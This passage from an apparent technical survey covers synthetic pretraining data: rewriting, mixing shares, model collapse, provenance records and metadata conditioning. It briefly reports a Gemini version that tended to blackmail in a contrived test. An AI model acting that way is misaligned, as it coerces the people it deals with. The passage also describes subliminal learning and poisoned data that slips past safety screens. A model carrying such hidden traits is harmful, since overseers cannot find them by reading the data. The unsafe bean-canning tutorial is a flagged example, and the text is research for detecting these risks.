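The choice of generator also affects the form of the synthetic text. Niklaus and colleagues asked several models to turn web pages into mathematical word problems. Of 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with "Problem:". SmolLM2, a model of the same size, followed instructions less well, and only 68 percent of its outputs in a smaller sample had complete solutions. But its outputs were more varied, and models trained on its rewrites scored higher on benchmarks (an average of 16.55 across four rewriting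 formats, compared with 14.49 for Qwen 3). Both models rewrote the same seeds, so the seeds' records can't explain the difference.

### How a rewrite hides a doubtful page

Suppose a hobbyist posts this: "gran allways did her green beans 20 min in boiling water then sealed em, kept all winter, never had a problem!!" A commenter correctly replies that beans need a pressure canner. Boiling water doesn't kill the spores that cause botulism, and green beans aren't acidic enough to stop the spores from growing in the jar. A classifier for educational quality gives the page 1 out of 5.

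A generator then rewrites the page as a tutorial:

> **Preserving green beans at home.** 1. Pack the washed beans into clean jars. 2. Process the jars in boiling water for 20 minutes. 3. Seal the jars and store them through the winter.

This method is unsafe. Green beans are low in acid, and boiling water doesn't kill the spores that cause botulism, so plain green beans must be pressure canned using a tested recipe.

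The tutorial scores 4, and the dangerous advice is unchanged. The bad spelling, the reliance on one grandmother, and the comment are gone, so nothing is left that might make a reader suspicious.

The classifier is working correctly, because the tutorial is clearer. On the open web, a clarity score is also some evidence of accuracy, since people who check their facts tend to write carefully too. After a text is rewritten, its clarity score no longer provides that evidence.

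Rewriting pages before filtering them can raise the share with errors, as a hypothetical example shows. A dataset has 5,000 careful pages, of which 2 percent contain a serious error, and 5,000 careless pages, of which 20 percent do. A quality filter passes 90 percent of the careful pages and 10 percent of the careless ones, and within each group, errors don't affect a page's chance of passing. Then 5,000 pages pass, and 190 of them, or 3.8 percent, have errors. If a generator rewrites all the pages first without correcting any errors, and 90 percent of both groups then pass, 990 of the 9,000 pages that pass have errors, or 11 percent. Even if the generator corrects half the errors, the rate is 5.5 percent, which is still higher than without rewriting.

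Developers have a good reason to rewrite poor pages. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote pages that scored 0 or 1 for educational value and mixed them half and half with pages that scored 4 or 5. A model trained on this mix averaged 12.99 on their benchmarks, compared with 11.82 for one trained only on the good pages and 8.83 for one trained only on the original poor pages. However, the benchmarks don't test whether the rewritten pages are true.

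Developers can fix this by keeping the seed's score and address next to the new score. They could then treat the bean tutorial like the outdated tax guide, as an example of clear instructions but not a source of facts. Reliability checks also work better before the rewrite removes the clues they depend on.

### How much synthetic text to mix in

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to find out when synthetic text helps. Their natural text was unfiltered Common Crawl. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to generate three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rephrased in clear and polished English, web pages rephrased as questions and answers, and textbook chapters. The trained models had 100 million to 3 billion parameters and saw up to 200 billion tokens, of which 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent were synthetic. The researchers measured how well each model predicted held-out text from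 15 collections.

Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text, but a mix of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same prediction loss five to ten times faster at larger data budgets. A search for the best share of rephrased text, using about 400 more models, suggested roughly 30 percent. This figure is approximate because the search tested no shares between 20 and 50 percent.

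Textbook-style data did worse, and on its own it gave notably higher loss than web text. A mix with 33 percent textbooks did better than plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with 67 percent stayed behind. For small models and small data budgets, the best share of textbooks was often under 5 percent.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, revisited the question and charged the cost of rewriting against the training budget. For general text, they estimated that the best share of rewrites rises from under 10 percent at $3 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations to 32 percent at $10^{22}$, where it levels off. They checked this by training models at the larger budget with 0, 32, 50 and 100 percent rewrites, and 32 percent gave the best predictions. So "about 30 percent" holds up for general text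 at larger budgets. It doesn't hold for other goals:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Prediction of varied text | About 30% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Prediction of varied text, largest budget | 32% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Question answering | Rises toward 77% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Mathematics and code | Rises to 100% |
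| Niklaus and colleagues | Average of 12 benchmarks | 60–80% |

Roberts and colleagues explain the last step to 100 percent by what their rewriter, SmolLM2, had itself been trained on, which included special collections of mathematics and code that were better than anything in their web text. A model that learns mathematics from SmolLM2's rewrites is partly learning from those collections indirectly. If one of them turned out to contain test questions, nobody could discover the connection from the seeds, because it runs only through SmolLM2.

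That is only part of the benefit of rewriting. In another experiment, Roberts and colleagues used rewriters trained only on the same 5 billion tokens as the model they were helping to train. Mixing in the rewrites still worked better than repeating the natural text at every model size up to 3 billion parameters.

In some settings, the share of synthetic data hardly matters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares three datasets of 10 billion tokens each, used late in training: real web text, synthetic questions and answers made from the same documents, and a mixture of the two. The average scores were 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439, respectively.

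The poor result for textbooks also needs a qualification. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, built synthetic textbooks with a planned table of contents and used them to replace natural books late in training, which raised the average score by 1.09 points. Treating each section of the same generated text as a separate document lost 1.02 points. A record of who wrote each section would be the same in both cases, so the lineage also has to include how the pipeline assembled the sections.

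A developer can only set the synthetic share of a training mix accurately if the labels are right. If a fifth of the supposedly natural text is model-written, a mix labelled 30 percent synthetic is actually $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2$, or 44 percent, synthetic. To limit this problem, Roberts and colleagues kept only documents from crawls before 2023. Developers whose pipelines discard crawl dates can't do this and have to try to detect unlabelled synthetic text from its wording, which is much less certain.

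### Model collapse

Everything so far concerns one round of generation. If models train on the output of earlier models over many rounds, quality can decline until the latest model is useless. Researchers call this model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues showed in work from 2023 and 2024 that the rarest parts of the original data disappear first.

A toy version has no language in it at all:

1. Draw $n$ numbers from a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$ (variance measures how spread out the numbers are).
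2. Fit a new bell curve to those numbers.
3. Draw $n$ new numbers from the fitted curve and throw the old ones away.
4. Return to step 2.

The usual way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the observed numbers most probable. The variance it chooses is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. But that mean sits right in the middle of this particular sample, closer to it than the true mean would. The distances therefore come out a little too small, and the expected variance shrinks by a factor of $(n-1)/n$ in every round. After $k$ rounds,

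$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k.$$

With $n = 100$, each round removes 1 percent of the expected variance, and 100 rounds leave $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent.

There is a standard correction for this bias: divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$. The expected variance then stays constant. Yet Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the variance in each run still falls to zero. The reason is that gains and losses multiply. A rise of 20 percent followed by a fall of 20 percent leaves 96 percent, so random ups and downs wear the variance away even when they average out. With 100 numbers per round, a typical run has about 36 percent of its variance left after 100 rounds. A few runs with very high variance keep the average up. (Without the correction, a typical run is down to about 13 percent.)

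The same thing happens to words. If a word is missing from one round's data, the next model never learns it, and the word can't return in later rounds. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word that appears once in the original data has a 63 percent chance of appearing in the first generated dataset, but only a 16 percent chance of surviving ten rounds. A word that appears 50 times is almost certain to survive all ten. In training data, a fact found on only one or two pages is like the rare word.

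In these toy models, collapse is slow for anything common, because the time it takes grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and training sets are very large. Real generators can lose variety faster, since developers often set them to favor likely words.

#### Keeping the old data

Step 3 throws the old numbers away, and Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that this isn't how training data works. New text joins the old text on the web. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories, then had each model write a new dataset of the same size for the next one. When the new stories replaced the old, the models got steadily worse at predicting held-out stories. When the new stories joined the old, performance stayed the same or improved. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in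 this experiment was itself synthetic. What mattered was that it stayed fixed.)

They also proved a limit for a simpler model that fits straight-line relationships. If each round replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulates, round $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ as much error as the first, and the total can't exceed

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

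times the first round's error. More data alone doesn't achieve this. When the researchers discarded the original data but generated a larger synthetic dataset each time, the error grew more slowly but still without limit.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) extends the argument for bell curves to show that accumulation can prevent collapse even when real data shrinks to a vanishing share of the pool.

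A limit on total error doesn't protect every detail. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments with images of faces, models trained on accumulated data still produced the main kinds of variation but apparently stopped producing glasses and accessories. Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several, including any increase in error, the loss of rare cases, and the appearance of content unlike anything in the real data. Kang and colleagues looked at a single round and found no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but with textbook-style text they saw patterns that collapse theories predict. That fits the table of seeds and generators, since a rephrased page brings in outside facts and a generated chapter brings in very few.

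#### Checking the output

Another line of work filters synthetic data through a verifier, such as a program that runs generated code or a model that grades answers. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this for linear regression and finds that verified data can make the next model strictly better, but the result depends on the amount of synthetic data and the verifier's selectivity and bias. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies the same approach without additional real answers. It cites experiments in which a verified subset beat unverified synthetic data and sometimes even the full human-written dataset.

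The verifier is an outside signal, which raises the limit set by the data processing inequality, but it adds information only where its judgments are correct. If it treats 20 minutes in boiling water as enough for green beans, it will pass the bad tutorial and reject a correct one.

#### Which remedies need labels

| Approach | Does the developer need to know which documents are synthetic? |
|---|---|
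| Choosing the best share of rephrased text | Yes |
| Adding fresh real data with a chosen weight | Yes |
| Keeping a fixed fraction of human text | Yes |
| Keeping all earlier data | No, as long as nothing removes it |
| Verification | No, if the verifier checks every document |

*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes the third approach, which keeps some human text and adds generated text to it, as a simple remedy. The approach is simple only if the people using it can still tell which text is human.

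A quality filter can undo the fourth approach unless the developer labels the originals. The approach appears to need no records, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues assumed a future in which synthetic text floods the web without control. But suppose a developer rebuilds the training mix every year from the highest-scoring tenth of the pool. If rewrites score higher than their seeds, as the bean tutorial did, they will push the seeds out of the mix. The archive will still accumulate, but the training mix will come close to replacing originals with rewrites. To prevent this, the developer has to reserve space for originals, which again requires labels.

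### Why reading the text is not enough

A careful developer might hope to skip all this record-keeping and simply inspect the synthetic data for anything undesirable. Subliminal learning is the best evidence that this can fail. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats.
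2. They ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers.
3. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They train a student on what remains. The student starts as a copy of the same base model and never sees the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

One student model in a study by Feng and colleagues, trained on 25,800 number lists, named the cat 87 percent of the time, although a reader would have found no mention of cats in its training data.

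That student learned through a very small adapter, an add-on that developers can train without changing the model's parameters. When the researchers trained all the parameters on the same lists, the student named the cat only 3 percent of the time. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded from similar results, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, that the effect is a quirk of such adapters (LoRA is the usual kind) and is strongest at medium sizes. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each size and found that the effect weakened steadily as adapter size increased. They also found that the effect returns when all parameters are trained on much more data. The effect clearly depends on how the student learns, but these results suggest it is too strong to call it an artifact of LoRA.

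Whether the trait shows up also depends on how people test for it. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, students mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of answers when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training examples. Without those instructions, the figure was about 13 percent, close to the untrained model's 9 percent. So testing the student can miss the trait as well.

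#### Where the signal is

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for what carries the preference. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists had no order or pattern left from the teacher, but they still passed on 40 to 92 percent of the preference in small Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. At least in Pythia, then, much of the signal is in the frequencies across thousands of documents, and inspecting documents one at a time can't reveal it.

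Tang and colleagues also passed on preferences without any text from the teacher. The student wrote the training text and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token, so anyone who inspected the text would have seen only the student's writing.

Inspection does work in some related cases. In Feng and colleagues' phantom transfer experiment, a teacher model with a hidden preference answers ordinary questions, and another model, told of the preference, removes suspicious answers. A student trained on the remaining answers still picks up the preference. But later investigators found that people and models could often spot subtle traces of it in those answers.

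#### The shared base model

Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student must start from the same base model. Later results mostly support a weaker version of this claim. Tang and colleagues trained many pairs of small Pythia models and compared each student with control students, which had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
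|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), however, found no effect across model families. A Qwen student that learned from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats named the cat in 1.2 percent of answers, compared with 2.0 percent before training. A shared base model seems to make the effect strong, while it is weak or absent between unrelated models.

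A teacher model can also pass a skill to a student through training data unrelated to that skill. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher trained to count letters in words, which it did with 97.6 percent accuracy. A student from the same base model got better at counting letters by training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, though it remained far less accurate than the teacher. A control student, trained on the base model's answers to the same questions, stayed at 26.6 percent. A student from a different model family did not improve.

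This makes a record of lineage directly useful. A list of numbers doesn't show which model generated it or which base model that generator was built on, but these facts largely determine whether the list is a risk to a particular student. A buyer with that record can avoid data from a teacher related to their own model, or at least test for the teacher's known faults.

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found something similar in a version of Gemini that was confused about dates and tended to blackmail in a contrived test. Both faults came largely from the teacher model that wrote its example answers. For certain small sets of questions, removing the examples left the faults in place, but having a different teacher answer the same questions removed them. A developer can try this only if the records show which teacher wrote each answer.

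Deliberately harmful training data can also pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, as *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* showed (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Developers can't rely on clean data to dilute poisoned data, because adding it can make the poison stronger, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026).

### The generation record

A record for synthetic data needs to include the seed's identifier, the generator and its version, the prompt, the sampling settings, the checks applied and the share of outputs rejected.

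The seed's identifier links to the original's address, licence and quality scores. If a document has several seeds, the record needs all their identifiers. In a provenance polynomial, the generator can be included as a factor in the product, so that setting that factor to zero identifies everything that depended on the generator.

"Generator and version" should include the base model, since subliminal learning depends heavily on it. Developers don't always publish what a model was built from, and this is hard to trace afterwards.

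The prompt includes any standing instructions, which held the only written evidence of the bias in the cat experiments. Even a prompt without such a bias has large effects. When Niklaus and colleagues changed only the prompt, keeping the same generator and seeds, benchmark averages ranged from 11.81 to 15.31.

Sampling settings control how the generator picks each token. The most important is temperature. At low temperatures the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes it pick less likely ones more often. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data in each round, models got worse faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. The length limit also matters, because a rewrite that reaches it stops before the end, perhaps just before the warnings.

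For each check, the record should name the checker and its version and give the result. But "passed" means little without the share rejected. Suppose a checker rejects 90 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones, and two generators use it:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers right before the check | 50% | 90% |
| Share rejected | 47.5% | 13.5% |
| Answers wrong among those that passed | 9.5% | 1.2% |

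Both sets of answers have passed the same check, but one has eight times the error rate of the other. A buyer who sees only the surviving answers can't tell the sets apart. The share of answers rejected is a strong hint, and anyone who also knows the checker's error rates can calculate each set's error rate.

This information takes little space. The prompt, settings and share rejected are the same for a whole run, so a pipeline can store them once and give each document a short run number. Niklaus and colleagues' dataset, FinePhrase, has 1.35 billion documents. Storing a 16-byte seed identifier and a 4-byte run number for each would take 27 gigabytes, compared with about 2 terabytes for the text, assuming roughly four bytes per token.

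Here is the record for the bean tutorial and for a quiz question that a second model made from it. The question is how long to process jars of green beans in boiling water, and the answer given is 20 minutes.

| Field | Tutorial T-77 | Quiz question Q-912 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Web page W-104 | Tutorial T-77 |
| Generator and version | Model A, version 2.1 | Model B, version 1.0 |
| Base model | A-base | B-base |
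| Prompt | "Rewrite as a step-by-step tutorial" | "Write one question with its answer" |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, limit 1,024 tokens | Temperature 0.3, limit 256 tokens |
| Checks applied | Language and length: passed | Answer agrees with seed: passed |
| Share rejected in this run | 4% | 31% |
| Quality score of seed | 1 | 4 |
| Quality score of output | 4 | 5 |

The quiz question passed a strict check that rejected almost a third of the outputs, but the check only compared the answer with the tutorial, which was wrong. The question scored 5 and its seed scored 4, so neither score gives a reason for doubt. To find one, someone has to follow the seeds back two steps to W-104, which has a score of 1 and the comment about pressure canners. A pipeline can make this easier by copying the lowest score of any ancestor into each new record.

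An engineer can also follow the links from a source page to the text generated from it. If the pipeline made four rewrites of W-104 and five quiz questions from each rewrite, the page has 24 synthetic descendants. An engineer who traces a model's bad advice to Q-912 and deletes only that question leaves the other 23 in the training data.

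## Training models with source and quality labels attached

Ordinarily, models are trained on text alone, whether it comes from an encyclopedia or a forum. A developer who has kept each document's web address and quality score can instead use metadata conditioning, which puts a label, such as the website's name or a quality score, before the document's text. The model then predicts the text with the label as context.

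### How metadata conditioning works

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a two-stage method called MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown".

1. For the first 90 percent of training, each document starts with its site's address, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org".
2. For the last 10 percent, documents come without labels.

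In the first stage, the training loss (the penalty for bad predictions) covers only the document. If $m$ is the label and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the document's tokens, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid m, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The sum leaves out the label's own tokens because, in early experiments, training the model to predict addresses slightly lowered its test scores.

The second stage prepares the model for ordinary use, when nobody supplies a label. A model that saw labels until the end of training averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training and 56.7 for MeCo.

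### Why a label might help

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the idea with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, a model has to guess from the text so far which source it is reading. Its prediction is an average over the possible sources, weighted by how likely each one seems. If $c$ is the text so far, $w$ the next token and $s$ a source, then

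$$P(w \mid c)=\sum_s P(s \mid c)\,P(w \mid c,s).$$

With a source label, a model doesn't have to infer a page's source from its text. Suppose a fifth of all pages about canning come from a food-safety agency and the rest from hobby forums. After the words "Process green beans in a", the agency's pages continue with "pressure canner" 98 percent of the time and the forums' pages 60 percent. If the text so far gives no clue to the source, the best prediction without a label is $0.2 \times 0.98 + 0.8 \times 0.6$, or about 68 percent. With a label, the model can learn 98 percent for the agency and 60 percent for the forums, so the forum pages don't lower its prediction for the agency's pages.

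Some evidence suggests that models use labels this way. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, who mixed invented biographies with unrelated text. Putting a special marker in front of the biographies increased how much of them a model could memorize.

But the names themselves don't seem to matter. When Gao and colleagues replaced every site's address with a random string, the benchmark average was still 56.7. The model only needed labels that showed which documents belonged together. It may learn that some groups are more useful than others, or it may simply organize what it learns by group. The researchers suggest both explanations and don't know which is right.

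### How much training it saves

In MeCo's main test, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with labels on 160 billion tokens matched the benchmark performance of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens, using one third less data. Labels also helped models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the 1.6-billion-parameter model on two other web datasets. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each experiment. The gain appeared only on benchmarks, as the labelled model was no better at predicting held-out text.

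In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value. They labelled 90 percent of the text and mixed in the unlabelled 10 percent throughout. With full web addresses as labels, the model performed as well after 60 billion tokens as it did with ordinary training on 100 billion.

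Quality scores did not speed up training, and neither did labels for topic and format. Adding a quality score to the web address cancelled the address's benefit, lowering the average over nine benchmarks from 47.8 to 46.1, below the 46.7 of ordinary training. The researchers also tried the MeCo recipe and got 46.7, no gain over ordinary training. They suggest that differences in the data, model and testing software may explain this. Both teams found that web addresses help, but the size of the benefit depends on how the models are trained and tested.

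### Fine and coarse quality scores

Six months later, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Beyond URLs* that quality scores do speed up training. The two results are compatible because the studies used different scores.

The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu scores each page from 0 to 5, with decimals. The earlier study used scores rounded to whole numbers. FineWeb-Edu had already dropped pages that rounded to less than 3, so the label could only be 3, 4 or 5. The later study also tried scores with one decimal place, written as numbers from about 25 to 50. With this label, the model trained on 60 billion tokens again matched one trained the ordinary way on 100 billion.

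The researchers also tried putting each label after the text, so that the model had to predict it. The table shows the nine-benchmark averages.

| Label | Possible values | Label before text | Label after text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full web address | Very many | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, rounded | 3 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, one decimal | About 26 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 576 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
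| Topic and format in a model's own words | Unlimited | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| No label (ordinary training) | – | 46.7 | – |

The gains are small, though the researchers averaged three runs for each setting that beat ordinary training. Both papers list the same result on every benchmark for placing the rounded score before the text. These results probably come from a single run, so there is less evidence that coarse scores fail than two separate runs would provide.

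*Beyond URLs* concludes that labels placed before the text help only when they are fine-grained. The number of possible values can't fully explain this, because a label with 576 combinations of topic and format didn't help, while a quality label with about 26 levels did. It is safer to conclude that a finer version of a label works better than a coarser version of the same label.

*KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) labelled documents by source type (such as "academic" or "personal"), content type and how long the information is likely to stay valid. The scheme has only 440 combinations, yet models with 300 million and 600 million parameters learned about 30 percent faster, even though the tests used no labels. The model that assigned the labels read each page's URL as well as its text, so the labels could contain information that the text didn't.

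The best precision for a quality score depends on how the score is used. When the label came after the text, the rounded score worked better than the finer one. The researchers suspect that too much of the model's training went into predicting the second digit. One decimal place was enough for the speed-up, though none of these experiments tested whether more would help. This is another reason to store the raw score, which a developer can round later.

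### The cost for short prompts

Labels can also make a model worse. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used an artificial language so they would know exactly what each label meant. Its strings came from five levels of grammar rules with two alternatives at each level, giving $2^5 = 32$ grammars. The labels revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices behind a string. In the labelled runs, half the training strings had blanks in place of labels.

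A small 12-layer model then received the beginning of a string, without a label, and had to complete it grammatically. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Choices revealed in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

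The ordinary model usually succeeded when given only five symbols, while the fully labelled model never did. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the grammar choices from the models' internal activations. After short prompts, these classifiers did no better than chance on models trained with three or five labels. A model that often gets the source from a label seems not to learn to infer it from a few words. In the equation for unlabelled text, it has learned $P(w \mid c,s)$ well and $P(s \mid c)$ badly.

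The effect is milder in real text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, web addresses raised the benchmark average by 1.1 points when each prompt included five solved examples, but by only 0.2 points when it included none. Rounded quality scores lowered the average without examples from 46.7 to 45.8. The damage may be smaller because an address reveals much less about a page than a full list of grammar choices reveals about a string. A developer who trains with labels should therefore test the model on short prompts as well as long ones.

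### Labels in the prompt

Users can also put a label in front of their question. Gao and colleagues tested a MeCo model on a set of common-sense questions without giving it solved examples. It scored 54.7 percent with no address in the prompt, 60.9 percent when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 percent when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

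Coarse quality labels seem to work best when models are trained with them attached. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade documents on five levels from "low" to "high". They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 106 billion tokens, labelling only some of the mathematics and code. The average score over eight benchmarks rose from 43.1 to 48.7. But the test prompts could include a quality label, and in a related experiment, models tested without one did about as well as ordinary models. Replacing the five labels with written critiques of one or two sentences raised scores by 2.6 points on average, although scores on one mathematics benchmark fell.

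Country labels help models answer questions whose answers vary by country, such as when the school year starts. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of news, with and without each article's web address, country and continent. They asked the models the same questions about two countries, naming the country in the prompt. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with labels shifted toward the right answer for both countries in 24.1 percent of pairs, compared with 21.4 percent for the one trained without them. For 1-billion-parameter models, the figures were 7.8 and 6.0 percent. A developer can get these modest gains only if the pipeline has kept each article's country.

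### Larger models

The largest model in these comparisons of web-address labels had 8 billion parameters and trained on 80 billion tokens, far less than a leading model. Two reports from 2026 describe larger training runs with other kinds of labels.

Cui and colleagues took a 12-billion-parameter model already trained on 12 trillion tokens and trained it further on code. With quality labels, it solved 65.8 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, compared with 55.2 percent without. When they started from a model trained on 18 trillion tokens, labels raised the HumanEval score by 10.3 points but lowered the score on another programming benchmark by 4.7. Across their experiments, labels cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of up to 2.8, including the computing used to grade the documents.

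*Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a released model with 196 billion parameters. Its developers began every training text with labels for its type, language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was trained to predict both the labels and the text, and after that only the text. The developers evidently considered labels worth using at full scale, but we can't tell how much the labels helped, because the report's ablations (experiments that change one part at a time) don't include a version without them.

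### Training a model to name its sources

After training, a developer may want to know which dataset led the model to give a bad answer. One approach is to search the training data for similar text. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead train the model to name the dataset.

Each training example is a question and an answer, and the model sees it in two forms. In the normal form, it learns to give the answer. In the debug form, a special marker comes before the question, and the model learns to give the answer followed by a tag for the dataset. The total loss is

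$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer and tag}},$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the debug form. Users who don't include the marker get ordinary answers.

The researchers tested DebugLM with two 8-billion-parameter models and five datasets: facts about fictitious authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, unsafe requests and hazardous scientific knowledge. On new questions from the same datasets, the models named the correct dataset about 96 percent of the time. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier did slightly better, at about 98 percent, but DebugLM did better when the researchers replaced the dataset tags with finer ones, including 199 for individual authors.

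The models can also learn to refuse questions that draw on a chosen dataset. They refused nearly all of those questions and almost none that drew on other datasets. A developer can use this to quickly block a faulty source before retraining.

These results are weaker evidence of tracing than they look. The five datasets cover such different subjects that a model could often pick the right tag from the question's topic. The accuracy figure measures whether the tag matches the dataset the question came from, not whether that dataset caused the answer. To test causation, a developer would have to remove the dataset, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed.

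Another test used questions that combined facts from two sources. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared among them. DebugLM succeeded more than 99 percent of the time by this measure. Wrong tags didn't count against the model, although in practice they could lead an engineer to the wrong dataset.

Mo and colleagues also acknowledge that adding the method to a finished model requires further training, and that it may not work with millions of overlapping sources. Someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags. No larger test appears to have come out by early December 2026.

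Even if a model correctly tags its bean-canning advice as coming from the quiz dataset, an engineer still needs the generation records to trace the advice back to the forum post.

### What a developer gains from keeping records

Metadata conditioning gives developers a reason to keep records even if no buyer, court or regulator asks for them. A 1 percent saving on a 10 million dollar training run is worth 100,000 dollars. Storing fairly complete records for Olmo 3's web pool would cost about 840 dollars a year at the storage price assumed earlier.

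This incentive applies to the fields that speed up training, mainly addresses and quality scores. None of these experiments tested whether a licence label helps. The incentive also gives developers a reason to keep records but not to publish them, since they get the full benefit from a private file.

The labels don't have to be true either. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, random strings worked as well as real addresses. A developer could therefore mislabel every site and still get the speed-up, as long as each site always had the same wrong label, but the labels would be useless to an auditor. The researchers also improved answers to factual questions by putting an invented address, factquizmaster.com, in the prompt.

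A misleading label can teach the model something harmful. The bean tutorial scored 4 for quality, although the forum post used as its seed scored 1. If the developer labels the tutorial with a 4, the model learns to associate 20 minutes in boiling water with high-quality pages, and prompting for high quality may make that advice more likely. Labelling the tutorial with the lowest score among its ancestors would reduce this risk, but the developer can do that only if they have kept the seed's record.

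## Reconstructing where data came from when records are missing

Developers often work with datasets whose makers kept no document-level records. They can still look for evidence of where the data came from in the documentation, the text itself, or the behaviour of a model trained on it.

### Tracing datasets through their documentation

Developers often build new datasets from older ones for post-training (the later stage in which a model learns from example questions and answers), and many say so in a paper or README file. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn these statements into a family tree of datasets. They started with 83 popular datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and put each through four steps.

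1. A program checks that the dataset exists and finds its release date. It doesn't trace anything released before 2020 any further.
2. Models read the dataset's README, follow its links to code repositories, blog posts and papers, and collect the relevant text.
3. Other models pick out the datasets its makers actually built on, leaving out ones they only tested on or compared with. For each source, the models record how the makers used it, the supporting passage and a confidence level.
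4. Another model merges duplicate entries, matches informal names to exact datasets, and removes impossible links, such as a source newer than the dataset supposedly built from it. People review links with low confidence. The sources then join the queue and go through the same steps.

The resulting graph had 430 datasets and 971 links. Mathematical datasets had the longest chains of ancestors, because developers keep refining the same few collections.

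The graph can show that a developer has included the same data twice. For example, open-instruct-v1 includes the self_instruct dataset both directly and through Alpaca, which drew on it. When Li and colleagues compared the individual examples in open-instruct-v1, they found a redundancy rate of 46.48 percent. Seventeen of the 83 datasets had rates above 1 percent. These figures count only exact copies, so they exclude any reworded ones.

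#### Inherited test questions

Benchmark contamination also passes from one dataset to the next. The training dataset Caco-1.3M included two datasets that contained much of Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,406 olympiad-level problems, although it didn't include Omni-MATH directly.

| Dataset | Source of the leak | Omni-MATH problems found | Share of the benchmark |
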